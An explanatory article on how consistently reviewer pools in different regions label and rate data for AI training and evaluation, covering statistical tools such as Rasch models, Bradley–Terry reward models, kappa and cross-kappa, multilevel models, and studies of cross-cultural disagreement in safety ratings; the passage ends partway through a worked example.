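# Consistency of human oversight across regions and reviewer pools

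## What is distributed human oversight of an AI system?

Distributed human oversight means training and checking an AI system with the judgments of many people who work in different countries, languages and firms. A company that builds a chatbot or a content filter cannot define in code what makes an answer good or a post hateful, so it pays people to judge examples and uses their judgments as the standard for the system. Studies call these people raters, annotators, labelers or moderators. All of them are reviewers, because they label, rate, compare, approve or reject what goes into a system or comes out of it. A reviewer pool is a group of reviewers recruited or managed together, such as one contractor's staff in one city.

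Distributed oversight can involve a large number of people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in August 2026 that roughly 50,000 people had access to its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors vetted these people. With so many people working at a remove from the company, any common standard has to come from written rules, training and checks, and it is an open question how consistently different pools apply it.

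Outsiders know little about who the reviewers are. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite older figures in which half of OpenAI's crowd workers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and Anthropic's were largely white. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting reviewer demographics after 2022.

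People still matter for some of this work, even though AI models can now grade each other's answers. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current version November 2026) that AI-generated text has largely replaced human writing for example answers. For judging which of two answers is better, academic work finds that AI feedback does about as well as human feedback, yet the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those companies knows what mix of human and AI feedback they use.

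### From one judgment to a behavior

Suppose a company wants to train a classifier, a model that here sorts comments on a social network into hateful and acceptable. It starts by choosing comments for people to judge, and this choice affects how consistent those people appear. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, point out that collections of clear-cut cases can show very high agreement even under minimal instructions, so a company that chooses easy comments will conclude that its reviewers are consistent.

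The next element is routing, the rule for which pool reviews which item. Language is the obvious basis, and a network as large as Meta's has review sites in many countries to choose from. Routing also determines what anyone can later learn about the pools. If Tagalog comments go only to Manila and Polish ones only to Warsaw, a higher removal rate in Manila could mean stricter reviewers or nastier comments, and the company can't tell which from the removal rates alone.

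The reviewer then judges the comment under guidelines, the written rules for the task. These can be long. Röttger and colleagues mention a 300-page set for Facebook's moderators that leaked in 2021. Careful projects also train reviewers before the real work starts. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that applicants rated model answers on a five-point scale for qualities such as factual correctness and safety. Every annotator then went through a compulsory calibration phase, with individual reports and group debriefings about edge cases.

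Several reviewers usually judge the same comment, and the company needs an aggregation rule to turn their answers into training data. The company can take the majority answer, average the ratings, or keep every rating. This choice affects what information is lost. After a majority vote, for example, a comment that split five reviewers three to two looks the same as one on which all five agreed.

Finally, the company trains the classifier, adjusting it until its outputs match the aggregated labels, and then uses it on the millions of comments that no reviewer reads. If the pool that labeled most of the religious material had an unusual idea of what counts as hateful, that idea affects the classifier's decisions everywhere it runs, and users cannot trace it back to the pool. The process for a chatbot is the same, except that in the last step the company trains a reward model, which scores answers,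 instead of a classifier.

### Labeling, ruling and testing

Reviewers do more than produce training data. Some rule on live cases, as when a moderator decides whether to remove a user's post. Others test a system before release by rating its answers or trying to provoke bad ones. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces a passage from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document that describes the model and its tests. In that passage, Anthropic says it engages people through data work platforms for preference selection (which yields training data), safety evaluation and adversarial testing (a search for failures).

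Inconsistency among reviewers causes different harm in moderation, training and testing. When two moderators disagree about a live case, they treat two users unequally, but the harm is limited to those users and can be undone on appeal. When two pools disagree about training data, the inconsistency affects every later output. In testing, reviewers' judgments may not enter the model, but they can determine whether the company releases it or which of two candidates it releases. A company can also save its moderators' rulings and train the next classifier on them, so a hurried decision about one post can affect how later posts are moderated.

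### Noise, threshold shifts and item-by-pool disagreement

Reviewer pools can differ in ways that look alike in a summary figure but need different remedies. Suppose two pools of three reviewers score content from 1 (harmless) to 7 (extremely offensive), and the company removes anything that averages 4 or more. The scores below are invented, and the number after each arrow is the pool's average.

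| Comment | Pool A | Pool B, if merely stricter | Pool B, if it ranks the comments differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to a politician | 3, 5, 4 → 4 | 4, 6, 5 → 5 | 2, 4, 3 → 3 |
| Casual swearing | 4, 2, 3 → 3 | 5, 3, 4 → 4 | 5, 3, 4 → 4 |
| Joke about a religion | 2, 1, 3 → 2 | 3, 2, 4 → 3 | 5, 4, 6 → 5 |

Reviewers in Pool A gave the insult a 3, a 5 and a 4. It would have stayed up if only the first reviewer had seen it, and been taken down if only the second had. This is reviewer noise, variation between or within individuals that the rest of their pool does not share. It can be very large among professionals. *Noise*, which Sibony and Sunstein wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Some of that difference comes from judges who are consistently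 tough or lenient, some from mood and fatigue, and often the largest part from judges who rank the same cases differently.

Averaging several reviewers' judgments reduces the effect of their individual deviations. If those deviations are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of reviewers, so four reviewers halve it and nine cut it to a third. Adding reviewers does not remove a bias that everyone in the pool shares.

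A threshold shift is a shared quirk of the simplest sort. In the middle column Pool B scores every comment one point higher than Pool A, so it removes the swearing that Pool A leaves up. Subtract one point from all its scores and the pools agree perfectly. Examiners who grade essays have long had a formal version of this correction, the many-facet Rasch model:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that a reviewer gives score k rather than the score just below it. On the right side, θ is how offensive the comment actually is, δ is how demanding the question is, α is how reluctant the reviewer is to give high scores, and τₖ is the threshold between those two scores. Each reviewer has one α, which applies equally to everything they judge. Once a statistician has estimated α, the estimate of θ no longer depends on who did the scoring.

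Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, corrected for rater effects in OpenAI data in which 15 raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models. T5 was the best model on raw averages. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback moved to the top, ahead of summaries written by people. One of the two had drawn unusually harsh raters. The new ranking is tentative because they fitted the correction separately for each source, after a version that included the source as a factor did not produce usable estimates. They present the result as a proof of concept.

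Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish stress that the correction requires raters to overlap, meaning that some items go to more than one of them. Without overlap, a rater's strictness cannot be separated from the difficulty of the items, as with Manila and Warsaw above. The correction also requires each rater's strictness to stay constant. Strictness can drift over time, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calls for monitoring it. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) questions the usual assumption that a rater is equally strict toward every subject.

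When that assumption fails badly, the result is item-by-pool disagreement, shown in the last column of the table. Pool B's average is again one point above Pool A's, so a manager who looks only at averages would see the same mild strictness as before. Subtracting that point turns Pool B's scores into 2, 3 and 4, against Pool A's 4, 3 and 2. The company would then keep the insult and remove the joke, the reverse of what Pool A wants. Averaging the two pools' original scores is no better, because every comment gets 3.5. The company would remove nothing, and the three comments would appear equally offensive in the combined data, though neither pool rated them that way.

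The Rasch model can detect this, with an extra term that lets a reviewer's strictness vary by question or by subject. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) added such a term in *Rating the Raters*, which compared nine AI models with human raters of hate speech. In 82 of the 126 combinations of AI model and targeted group, the AI model's strictness differed from its general level by a statistically significant amount. The same term would work for pools of human reviewers. It only measures these differences, so somebody still has to decide whose ranking to use.

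Which of two human reviewer pools is stricter can change from one item to the next. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate English social media comments for offensiveness. Raters in Oceania judged a complaint about transgender students in athletics offensive, while raters in the Indian cultural sphere did not. The ratings were reversed for a comment asking whether public support for things like abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law, so no single correction for strictness can fix both disagreements. However, these comments were among those that divided the regions most, and an item could have as few as three raters per region, so noise may explain part of the reversal.

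### Applying a rule or giving a view

Whether a disagreement between reviewers is a mistake depends on what the company asked them to do. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines require reviewers to apply a set rule whatever they personally think, so if two reviewers disagree, either one of them misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap. Under descriptive guidelines, reviewers give their own views, as in a survey. Two reviewers can then disagree even though both did the job properly, and a majority vote discards the differences in opinion that the company wanted to learn about. However, sincere minority views are hard to tell from careless answers, because there is no right answer to check them against.

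To test how much the wording of instructions matters, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, another applied detailed guidelines, and the third applied a short definition of hate speech. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.20 for personal views, 0.78 for the detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the short definition. Telling people to apply a rule didn't increase agreement unless the rule was detailed, and without that detail people seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. The experiment compared instructions rather than reviewer pools, so it doesn't show whether one long document would produce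 as much agreement between reviewers in Manila and Warsaw as it did among these 20 people.

Real guidelines often mix hard rules with room for judgment. Under the accuracy instructions in the OpenAI summary data, a summary with any claim missing from the source could score at most 5 out of 7. The instructions for overall quality let raters weigh whatever else they felt was important. A pool that gives a summary with an unsupported claim a 6 for accuracy has made an error, but if two pools give it a 5 and a 6 for overall quality, the difference may just be taste.

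Data on which chatbot answer people prefer can reflect both reviewers' own views and rules they were given. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* treats differences in such data as human variety rather than annotation errors. That seems right when reviewers were asked for their own view, but too generous when they had a rule to apply. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional reviewers who are told to follow a given set of preferences do so or follow their own values.

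### Comparisons, reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

For chatbots, companies mostly collect comparisons, in which a reviewer sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert notes that this is far easier than writing a good answer. It also works when both answers are flawed. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of up to eight steps, but developers commonly keep only which answer the reviewer chose.

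To turn a heap of wins and losses into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry formula. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a reviewer preferring answer X to answer Y depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_X − r_Y))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With no gap, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%, so each further point adds less. The function also works backwards, so if 73% of reviewers pick X, X's score must be about one point higher.

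A reward model is typically a language model that developers have modified to output a single number, its estimate of r. During training, it scores both answers in each pair. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the reviewer's choice. This penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. The developers then have the chatbot write new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In this step, the reviewers' choices shape the chatbot's behavior through the reward model, which scores answers the reviewers never saw.

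Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore concludes that nobody should read a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Dispersed review also benefits, because a lenient reviewer who would score two answers 6 and 5 and a harsh one who would score them 3 and 2 both pick the same answer. A uniform shift in threshold does not affect the choice, so no Rasch model is needed to correct for it.

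Strictness about one particular quality still affects comparisons. If one pool is harder on risky advice and another is harder on unhelpful answers, they will pick different winners whenever the more cautious answer is also the less useful one. This is again item-by-pool disagreement. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, has no term for who made the choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of such annotator effects among the model's assumptions and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

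## How is disagreement between reviewer pools measured?

The simplest way to compare two reviewer pools is to give them the same items and count how often they agree. For example, one reviewer from each pool might read the same 100 comments and flag those that break a rule.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **A does not flag** | 5 | 65 | 70 |
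| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments, but chance alone would produce most of that agreement, because both reviewers pass most comments. If A had flagged 30 comments at random and B had flagged 20 at random, they would both have flagged about 6 (0.3 × 0.2) and both passed about 56 (0.7 × 0.8), and so agreed on about 62. Chance agreement rises as violations get rarer. Two people who each flag a random 5% of comments will agree on about 90% of all comments.

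Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes out the part due to chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the two reviewers above, kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.47, which means their agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

It is harder to say whether 0.47 is good or bad. Many researchers use a scale from 1977 on which 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate", and journals typically want at least 0.6. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, consider such fixed thresholds unreasonable for subjective questions put to people from different cultures. Agreement on whether online comments are toxic, for example, is usually only 0.2 to 0.4. A kappa of 0.47 between two pools could mean that the pools have different standards,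 or that the question is so hard that any two people would disagree this much, even within the same pool.

### Cross-kappa and its normalized form

To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues compare agreement between pools with agreement inside them. Their cross-kappa extends Cohen's statistic to pools of any size by always pairing a reviewer from one pool with a reviewer from the other:

κₓ = 1 − dₒ / dₑ

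The observed disagreement, dₒ, is the average disagreement between Pool A's and Pool B's ratings of the same item, calculated over every pair of ratings with one from each pool. With yes-or-no labels, a pair counts as 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they don't. With numerical scores, it counts as the square of the difference. The expected disagreement, dₑ, is the same average over all possible pairs between the pools, including ratings of different items. This is the disagreement that would occur if the ratings had nothing to do with the items. When each pool supplies one rating per item, cross-kappa is identical to Cohen's kappa, so the 0.47 above is also a cross-kappa.

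The next step is to divide by the geometric mean of the two within-pool agreements, κ_A and κ_B:

normalized κₓ = κₓ / √(κ_A × κ_B)

Wong and colleagues adapted this method from a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904 for correlations between noisy measurements. The method requires at least two reviewers from each pool to review the same items, because agreement within a pool can't be calculated otherwise.

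Suppose the cross-kappa is 0.47 and within-pool agreement is 0.60 in both pools. The normalized value is then 0.47 / 0.60, or 0.79. Reviewers agree less with the other pool than with their own colleagues, which points to a real difference between the pools. If the cross-kappa is still 0.47 but within-pool agreement is only 0.48, the normalized value is 0.99. A's reviewers then disagree with B's about as much as they disagree with each other, so the disagreement is reviewer noise, and aligning the two offices would not reduce it.

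A hundred comments are too few to draw either conclusion with confidence. The standard error of a kappa from a table like the one above is about 0.1, so the true cross-kappa could plausibly lie between 0.27 and 0.68, and the within-pool figures are uncertain too. Wong and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals for their statistics, but they suggest estimating them by bootstrap, which recalculates the statistic on many random resamples of the data.

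### Facial expressions in three cities

Wong and colleagues tried out their statistics on an unusually large dataset. Reviewers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur watched short videos of people's faces and ticked which of 30 emotions they saw, or "unsure". Reviewers in all three cities used the same labeling platform and form. The dataset covers 38,499 videos, with at most two reviewers from each city per video. The reviewers completed 127,078 forms, each with 31 yes-or-no answers, for a total of 3.9 million judgments.

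The table gives within-pool agreement for each city, then the cross-kappa for each pair of cities with its normalized value in parentheses.

| Emotion | Mexico City | Budapest | Kuala Lumpur | Mexico City–Budapest | Mexico City–Kuala Lumpur | Budapest–Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.47 (0.91) | 0.49 (0.85) | 0.50 (0.85) |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.27 (0.85) | −0.03 (−0.06) | −0.01 (−0.04) |
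| Awe | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.08 (0.69) | 0.04 (0.21) | 0.06 (0.28) |

For sadness, reviewers agree about as well across cities as within them, so a company could send videos of sad faces to reviewers in any of the three cities.

On contentment, reviewers in Mexico City agree fairly well with each other, and so do reviewers in Kuala Lumpur, but agreement between the two cities is no better than chance. (The small negative values are estimation error.) A manager who checked each office separately would have found both teams consistent and had no reason to suspect that they were labeling different things. Reviewers in Mexico City and Budapest do share an idea of contentment, so Kuala Lumpur differs from the other two.

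Ratings of awe show why cross-kappa needs to be normalized. Reviewers in Mexico City and Budapest hardly agree with others in their own city, so the cross-kappa of 0.08 between the two cities does not by itself indicate a cultural difference. After normalization, the two cities are moderately similar. Kuala Lumpur is again less similar.

Kuala Lumpur's reviewers had the highest within-pool agreement on all 31 labels, but this doesn't make them the best reviewers. High agreement can come from a group of very similar people, and Wong and colleagues warn that a crowd that agrees much more than a trusted reference group may be colluding or following oversimplified guidelines. The agreement figures cannot show whether any of this happened in Kuala Lumpur.

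How similar two pools are also depends on the label. The normalized value is at least 0.8 on 19 of the 31 labels for Mexico City and Budapest, 14 for Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, and only 6 for Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. A few of these values are meaningless. Two of the values for the label "shame" exceed 2, although perfect similarity would be 1. Within-pool agreement on shame in Mexico City was 0.02, and dividing by a number so close to zero can produce almost any number.

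*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) includes a fourth pool of international reviewers, who could come from any region. Overall agreement within this pool was 0.13, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 within the three city pools. Lower agreement would be expected if people in different regions read faces differently, because regional differences in a mixed pool appear as disagreement between individuals.

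They also analyzed a task in which low agreement did not come from differences between pools. Reviewers picked out the concepts relevant to a news video, and the researchers repeated the exercise twice, at least three months apart. Agreement was only 0.25 to 0.44 within pools, but it was about the same across the repetitions. Although individuals often disagreed, the share of the roughly 15 reviewers who chose each concept was stable, with correlations of at least 0.85 between any two rounds.

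### The group association index

Research on AI safety ratings commonly uses a simpler ratio, the group association index. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the agreement among a group's members divided by their agreement with everyone outside the group. A value of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as with outsiders, and a value above 1 means that they agree with each other more.

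Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the index to 104 people in the United States who had all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. White men scored 1.26, and they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women scored 0.54, so they agreed more with outsiders than with each other. The researchers take a value below 1 as a sign that the group contains subgroups with different views. A reviewer pool that a company defines by country could also contain such subgroups.

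To check whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers randomly reassigned the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculated the index each time. The result for White men remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, but the result for Asian women did not. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found much smaller differences in ratings of image safety, with values between 0.97 and 1.12 for groups defined by age, ethnicity or gender alone.

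The index can mislead because it uses only one group's internal agreement. Suppose within-pool agreement is 0.80 in Pool A and 0.30 in Pool B, and the cross-kappa is 0.47. Pool A's index is 1.7, which looks like a strong sign of a distinctive outlook. But the normalized cross-kappa is 0.97, because the pools see the items alike and Pool B's reviewers are just noisier. The normalized cross-kappa is therefore safer for comparing two pools.

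### When violations are rare

In content moderation, most items break no rule, which makes kappa hard to interpret. If two reviewers each catch 90% of violations, wrongly flag 1% of acceptable comments, and make their mistakes independently, their kappa is 0.83 when 20% of comments are violations. When only 1% are violations, kappa drops to 0.42, although raw agreement rises from 95% to 98%. The reviewers' error rates are the same, but about half of their flags are now false alarms, and two reviewers seldom raise the same false alarm. So one office may have a lower kappa than another simply because a smaller share of the content it receives breaks the rules.

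Real data show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets. Across eight languages, kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams, even though raw agreement was above 97% for both. They attribute the low kappa for scams to scams being rare and harder to label consistently.

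Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that reviewers put in one of them. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, reports both statistics. Two raters each approved 95% of the candidate items, and they agreed on 90.4%. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.01. AC1's estimate is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, so AC1 is 0.89.

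The near-zero kappa is accurate here, despite the higher AC1. Each rater rejected 5% of items, but the published figures imply that both rejected the same item in only about 0.2% of cases. They therefore agreed on which items were bad no more than chance would produce. *BanTMedQA* does not claim high chance-corrected agreement, and it kept only the items that both raters approved, so disagreements made the dataset smaller without adding disputed items to it. A company that relies on reviewers to find violations does not have this protection.

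AC1 tends to stay close to raw agreement when one category dominates, as the comparison in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows, so it shares raw agreement's main fault. Kappa's scale of "moderate" and "substantial" also can't be used to grade AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. A more direct check is the share of flags that coincide, which is twice the number of items both reviewers flagged divided by their total number of flags. This is 30 out of 50, or 0.60, in the example with 100 comments, and about 0.04 for the Bangla raters' rejections.

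Any measure of disagreement is unreliable when the sample contains too few relevant cases. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across languages. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 tweets shown to two pools would contain about three hateful ones, and any statistic about hate would depend on those three. Normalized cross-kappa avoids part of the problem because all the agreements in it come from the same items, but Wong and colleagues say its behavior with very rare categories still needs study.

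### Splitting a rating into its parts

Agreement statistics also don't separate threshold shifts from item-by-pool disagreement. If, in the example of 100 comments, Pool A's reviewer had flagged all 20 comments that Pool B's flagged, plus 10 more, the two would order the comments in the same way, and A's would merely be stricter. Kappa would be 0.74, the highest value possible when one reviewer flags 30 comments and the other flags 20. A company can't tell from a kappa below 1 whether adjusting a threshold would remove the disagreement.

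The alternative is to take the ratings themselves apart:

rating = overall average + item + pool + item-by-pool + reviewer + remainder

In the invented scores from earlier, Pool A's averages for the insult, the swearing and the religious joke were 4, 3 and 2, and Pool B, which was only stricter, gave 5, 4 and 3. The overall average is 3.5. Across both pools, the insult averages one point above that, the swearing matches it, and the joke is one point below. Across all three items, Pool A averages half a point below the overall average and Pool B half a point above. Adding the item's difference and the pool's difference to 3.5 gives each of the six averages exactly, so the item-by-pool part is zero.

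When Pool B instead gave 3, 4 and 5, every comment averaged 3.5 across the pools, so the item part is zero. The pool part is still −0.5 for Pool A and +0.5 for Pool B. The remaining differences are in the item-by-pool part, which is +1 in Pool A and −1 in Pool B for the insult, and the reverse for the joke.

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the total variance in ratings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models as raters, but the same reasoning holds for reviewer pools. When the ratings are used to rank items, only variation that changes the order counts as error. When they are compared with a fixed cutoff, uniform shifts in a pool's ratings also count. A moderation team that removes every item rated above 4 therefore has to account for both these shifts and item-by-pool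 disagreement.

A multilevel model makes such a split with real, incomplete data. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, use this one for ratings on a scale:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + β_C·Cᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Hᵢⱼ is reviewer i's rating of item j, and β₀ is the baseline. Cᵢ is the reviewer's group, here a set of countries with similar values in a worldwide survey, and β_C is each group's shift from the baseline. uᵢ is the reviewer's strictness, vⱼ is how unsafe the item is in general, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder. The model treats uᵢ and vⱼ as random draws from bell curves and estimates the curves' widths.

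Saakyan and colleagues test whether cultural group helps to predict ratings by fitting the model with and without the group term. They then use a likelihood ratio test to check whether the term improves the fit by more than chance would explain. They can also add age, gender and ethnicity to the model, so that an age difference between two regions' reviewers isn't mistaken for a difference in values. They prefer this method to agreement statistics, which need many ratings from every subgroup. In six of the eight datasets they examined, cultural group helped to predict ratings even after these adjustments.

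The term for personal strictness is essential because individual reviewers differ so much. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model to five raters who had judged the same 100 chatbot conversations. The strictest and most lenient raters were 2.49 logits apart, so the most lenient rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring ratings were about 12 times the strictest rater's. If one had worked in Manila and the other in Warsaw, a comparison of the two offices based only on these two people would have mistaken their personal difference for a large regional one.

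This model gives each group one β_C for all items, so it measures only threshold shifts. As with the Rasch model, measuring item-by-pool disagreement requires an extra term and enough reviewers per group on each item to estimate it. Saakyan and colleagues looked for items with this kind of disagreement in a separate analysis.

### Crossed and nested designs

All of these methods depend on which pools rated which items. In a crossed design, every pool rates the same items, while in a nested design, each pool rates its own. Partial crossing, where pools share only some items, can be enough to compare them. *Multilevel models for continuous outcomes* (2019) describes a study of examiners who each scored a different but overlapping mix of essays. The overlap let the researchers estimate each examiner's strictness, which varied more among less experienced examiners.

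Routing comments by language produces nested data, in which no item has ratings from two pools. Cross-kappa therefore can't be calculated, and stricter reviewers can't be distinguished from worse comments, as with Manila and Warsaw. Fitting a model doesn't solve this, because the fit is equally good if Manila's reviewers are estimated to be stricter and the comments they review milder by the same amount. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a manual page for Rasch software, warns that such data have infinitely many equally good solutions, but the software still prints one of them.

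In the tweet study by Tonneau and colleagues, for example, native speakers of each language labeled that language's tweets. They judged 0.60% of French tweets hateful, but only 0.11% of Portuguese ones. French speakers on Twitter may well have posted more hate, but the labels alone cannot rule out that the French annotators had a broader idea of it. As a precaution, all annotators worked from one codebook based on Twitter's policy, and the first author checked every tweet that had received at least one hate label. That check protects against overflagging in one language, but not against hateful tweets that none of the three annotators flagged.

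The Winsteps manual describes ways to compare pools that have no reviewers or items in common. An analyst can assume that the items in each group are equally severe on average, which is reasonable if items were assigned at random. Items divided by language are not, and the assumption would rule out any real difference between French and Portuguese Twitter. The analyst could instead assume that the pools are equally strict, but that is what the comparison is meant to test. The third option is to create overlap by having some reviewers switch panels or by sending some items to both, and the manual advises checking for gaps during data collection. When the pools work in separate languages, this requires bilingual reviewers or translations, and translation may change how insulting an item is.

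Multilevel models can hide the problem because they produce estimates even when the data are nested. One of the eight datasets in the study by Saakyan and colleagues is nested because raters from each culture judged a separate set of AI-generated images. Adding cultural group to the model reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 18% in that dataset, more than twice as much as in any other. Some of that reduction could reflect differences between the images rather than between the cultures. Saakyan and colleagues left this dataset out of their item-by-item comparison because of its design, but kept it in the regression.

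Nested designs can still be useful for comparing systems. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that when comparing summarizers, giving each annotator different documents is at least as reliable as having annotators share documents, and usually more reliable for the same amount of work. The annotators cover more documents that way, and each still sees summaries from all the systems. Similarly, a company comparing the quality of two chatbots' answers can let each region judge its own prompts, as long as every region judges both chatbots. But it can't use those ratings to find out which region is stricter.

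## How far do reviewers in different countries disagree, and why?

Reviewers in different countries judge the same content differently, but country is a very weak predictor of how strict an individual reviewer will be. The broadest evidence comes from Saakyan and colleagues, who looked for safety datasets that record reviewers' origins, age and gender, and found eight among 1,062 candidates.

They grouped countries using a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and demands for a say in public life. Countries with similar values and history form a cultural zone even if they are far apart, so the Philippines belongs to the Latin American zone.

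In six of the eight datasets, there is strong evidence that zone had an effect after adjustment for age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity, but the effect is small. Adding zone reduced the variance between reviewers by an average of 4.6% across all eight datasets. This overstates the effect because the nested dataset, in which each culture judged its own images, raises the average. Without that dataset, the average is 2.7%.

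One of the two datasets where zone added nothing drew 97% of its reviewers from a single zone, so it was unlikely to reveal a difference. The other covers AI-generated images, and its reviewers lived in Britain and the United States but were born in 50 countries. Zone predicted their ratings until the researchers added age, gender and ethnicity to the model. Ethnicity and zone of birth probably overlap too much in such a group to separate their effects.

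### Countries and individuals

In D3CODE, a dataset of comments rated for offensiveness by reviewers in 21 countries, the largest average gap between cultural zones is about half a point on a five-point scale. Reviewers in the African-Islamic zone were the strictest, rating comments 0.30 points higher on average than reviewers in the English-speaking zone did. Reviewers in the Confucian zone were the most lenient, averaging 0.19 points lower than the English-speaking zone.

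Two people from the same zone typically differ by more than that. The variances that Saakyan and colleagues publish imply an average difference of about 0.7 points in personal strictness. If a company picked one reviewer at random from the strictest zone and one from the most lenient, the first would be stricter about 71% of the time. These figures fit the title of a 2018 study by Salminen and colleagues that Davani and colleagues cite, *Online hate interpretation varies by country, but more by individual*.

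Nationality is a poor guide to one reviewer but a much better guide to an office's average, because personal differences average out in a big pool. A company therefore can't ignore countries. With 100 reviewers in each office, chance differences in who was hired would typically shift the gap between the offices by only 0.09 points, while the half-point gap between the zones would remain.

Regional averages can also hide opposite patterns inside the regions. Women rated D3CODE's comments 0.26 points higher than men did in the English-speaking zone, but 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. Saakyan and colleagues found clear evidence of such interactions only in D3CODE, but it was also the largest of the eight datasets and the only one that balanced age and gender within each zone. A company that hires mostly women in one country and mostly men in another could therefore misjudge how far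 the two countries differ.

### Items that only one culture calls unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues also searched for individual items that only one culture would call unsafe. For this they used the four quadrants of the values map, since the smaller zones had too few reviewers per item. Their procedure works like this:

1. Count how many reviewers from each quadrant judged the item, and how many of them judged it unsafe. Any rating above "completely safe" counts as unsafe, except in one dataset where that rule would have made every item unsafe.
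2. Leave out any quadrant with fewer than three votes, or whose reviewers all share one gender, age group or ethnicity. (They dropped the ethnicity condition for some datasets.)
3. For each remaining quadrant, estimate H, the probability that most people there would call the item unsafe. Before the votes come in, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely.
4. Multiply one quadrant's H by 1 − H for each of the others:

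S₁ = H₁ × (1 − H₂) × (1 − H₃) × (1 − H₄)

An item counts as culturally sensitive if S exceeds 0.5 for one quadrant. Across six datasets, an average of 10.5% of the items that at least two quadrants had judged met this cutoff. The share fell to 3.4% with a cutoff of 0.7 and to 0.4% with a cutoff of 0.9.

It is easy to read too much into the 10% figure, because a single vote can decide whether an item counts as a cultural difference. Suppose only two quadrants judged an item, with three votes each. Two reviewers in the first quadrant call it unsafe, and none in the second do. H is then 0.69 for the first quadrant and 0.06 for the second, so S is 0.69 × 0.94, or 0.64, and the procedure flags the item. If one of those two reviewers had voted the other way, S would have been 0.29 and the procedure would not have flagged the item.

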